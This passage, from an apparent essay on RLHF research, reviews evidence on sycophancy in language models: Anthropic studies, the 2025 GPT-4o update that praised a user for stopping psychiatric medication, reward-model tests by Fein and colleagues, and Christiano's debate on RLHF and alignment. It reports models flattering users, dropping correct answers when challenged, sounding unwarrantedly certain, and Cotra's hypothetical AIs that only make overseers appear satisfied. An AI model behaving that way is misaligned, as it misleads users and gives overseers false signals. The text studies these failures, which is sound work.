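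Much of the early evidence on sycophancy came from a company, Anthropic. In 2022 Perez and colleagues there found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did so more. In 2023 another Anthropic study, by Sharma and colleagues, found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a truthful one. The team released tests for the behaviour, including one of whether an assistant abandons a correct answer when the user asks, "Are you sure?" Casper and colleagues noted, however, that models with only pretraining also showed sycophancy, and considered it unclear how much RLHF contributed.

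On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days users were sharing examples of the model's extravagant praise, including congratulations to someone who had reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a note on 2 May, it explained that adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy and had dismissed its own testers' concerns.

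By this account, one reward signal restrained sycophancy and another encouraged it, so the fault was in what the ratings measured, not in reinforcement learning itself. Published research also did not prevent the problem. Tests for sycophancy had been public since 2023, but OpenAI released the update without adequately testing for it.

Academics have since measured sycophancy in more detail. In 2025 a Stanford team tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on mathematics and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. Fein and colleagues, also at Stanford, looked for the cause in the reward models. They used only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. Ideally, the reward model would still score the correct answer highest, whatever the user suggested.

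| Reward model | Backs a wrong suggestion | Backs a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's older model | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion parameters | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork, Qwen version, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama version, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen version, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |

The Llama version of Skywork's model led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, so a high score on a general test did not rule out the fault. The technique that had reduced length bias could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

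The same reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such a reward model could learn to sound certain without reason. OpenAI had suspected the opposite fault in InstructGPT, whose labelers were told to reward humility.

In 2026 Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard University analysed mathematically how RLHF amplifies a bias in preference data and derived a correction that penalizes unwarranted agreement. Among companies, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

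### Whether RLHF research is alignment research

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on RLHF but rejected a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He wanted researchers to justify their work by arguing that it addressed an important failure. His examples of such work included preventing failures that are too rare or too dangerous to train on, and getting correct answers to questions that people can't easily judge. He also wanted researchers to study cases where a model apparently has the right information but doesn't act on it, and to create small laboratory examples of failures that could one day be catastrophic.

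By that standard, much of the academic work was not alignment research. A new DPO loss that gains a point on AlpacaEval may make a model slightly more useful, but it addresses none of these failures. Work on sycophancy comes much closer to meeting the standard. Fein and colleagues tested reward models that could identify the right answer until a user suggested a wrong one, which resembles Christiano's third example. The main counts of RLHF papers don't separate these kinds of work, so the share that would meet his standard is unknown.

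Some critics in AI safety thought that even successful RLHF research could do harm by hiding problems, because a model trained not to do things that look bad may still do bad things that look fine. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of systems misleading the people who judge them. He also argued that basic methods have to exist before anyone can study how they fail, since people can make reasonable predictions about those failures but learn more by building a system and observing it.

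The history of sycophancy supports him. In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described "Sycophants" as hypothetical advanced AIs that try to make their overseers appear satisfied instead of doing what they really want. A year later, Anthropic measured a simple form of this behaviour in models trained with RLHF.

Casper and colleagues accepted RLHF as a tool for studying alignment but were warier of using it to make deployed systems safe. They cited Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution" and warned that relying on it without other safety measures risked "doubling-down on flawed approaches". Christiano also expected simple versions of the method to run into serious difficulties, so he and Casper's group differed more about how much to emphasize RLHF's limits than about the limits themselves.

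Christiano's argument justifies the early work better than it justifies later refinements. By 2024 anyone could download a model trained on human or AI preferences and study its failures. Open training methods still helped researchers do this. For example, researchers needed the versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its DPO stage to find that it became more sycophantic during that stage, though they did not need another variant of DPO.
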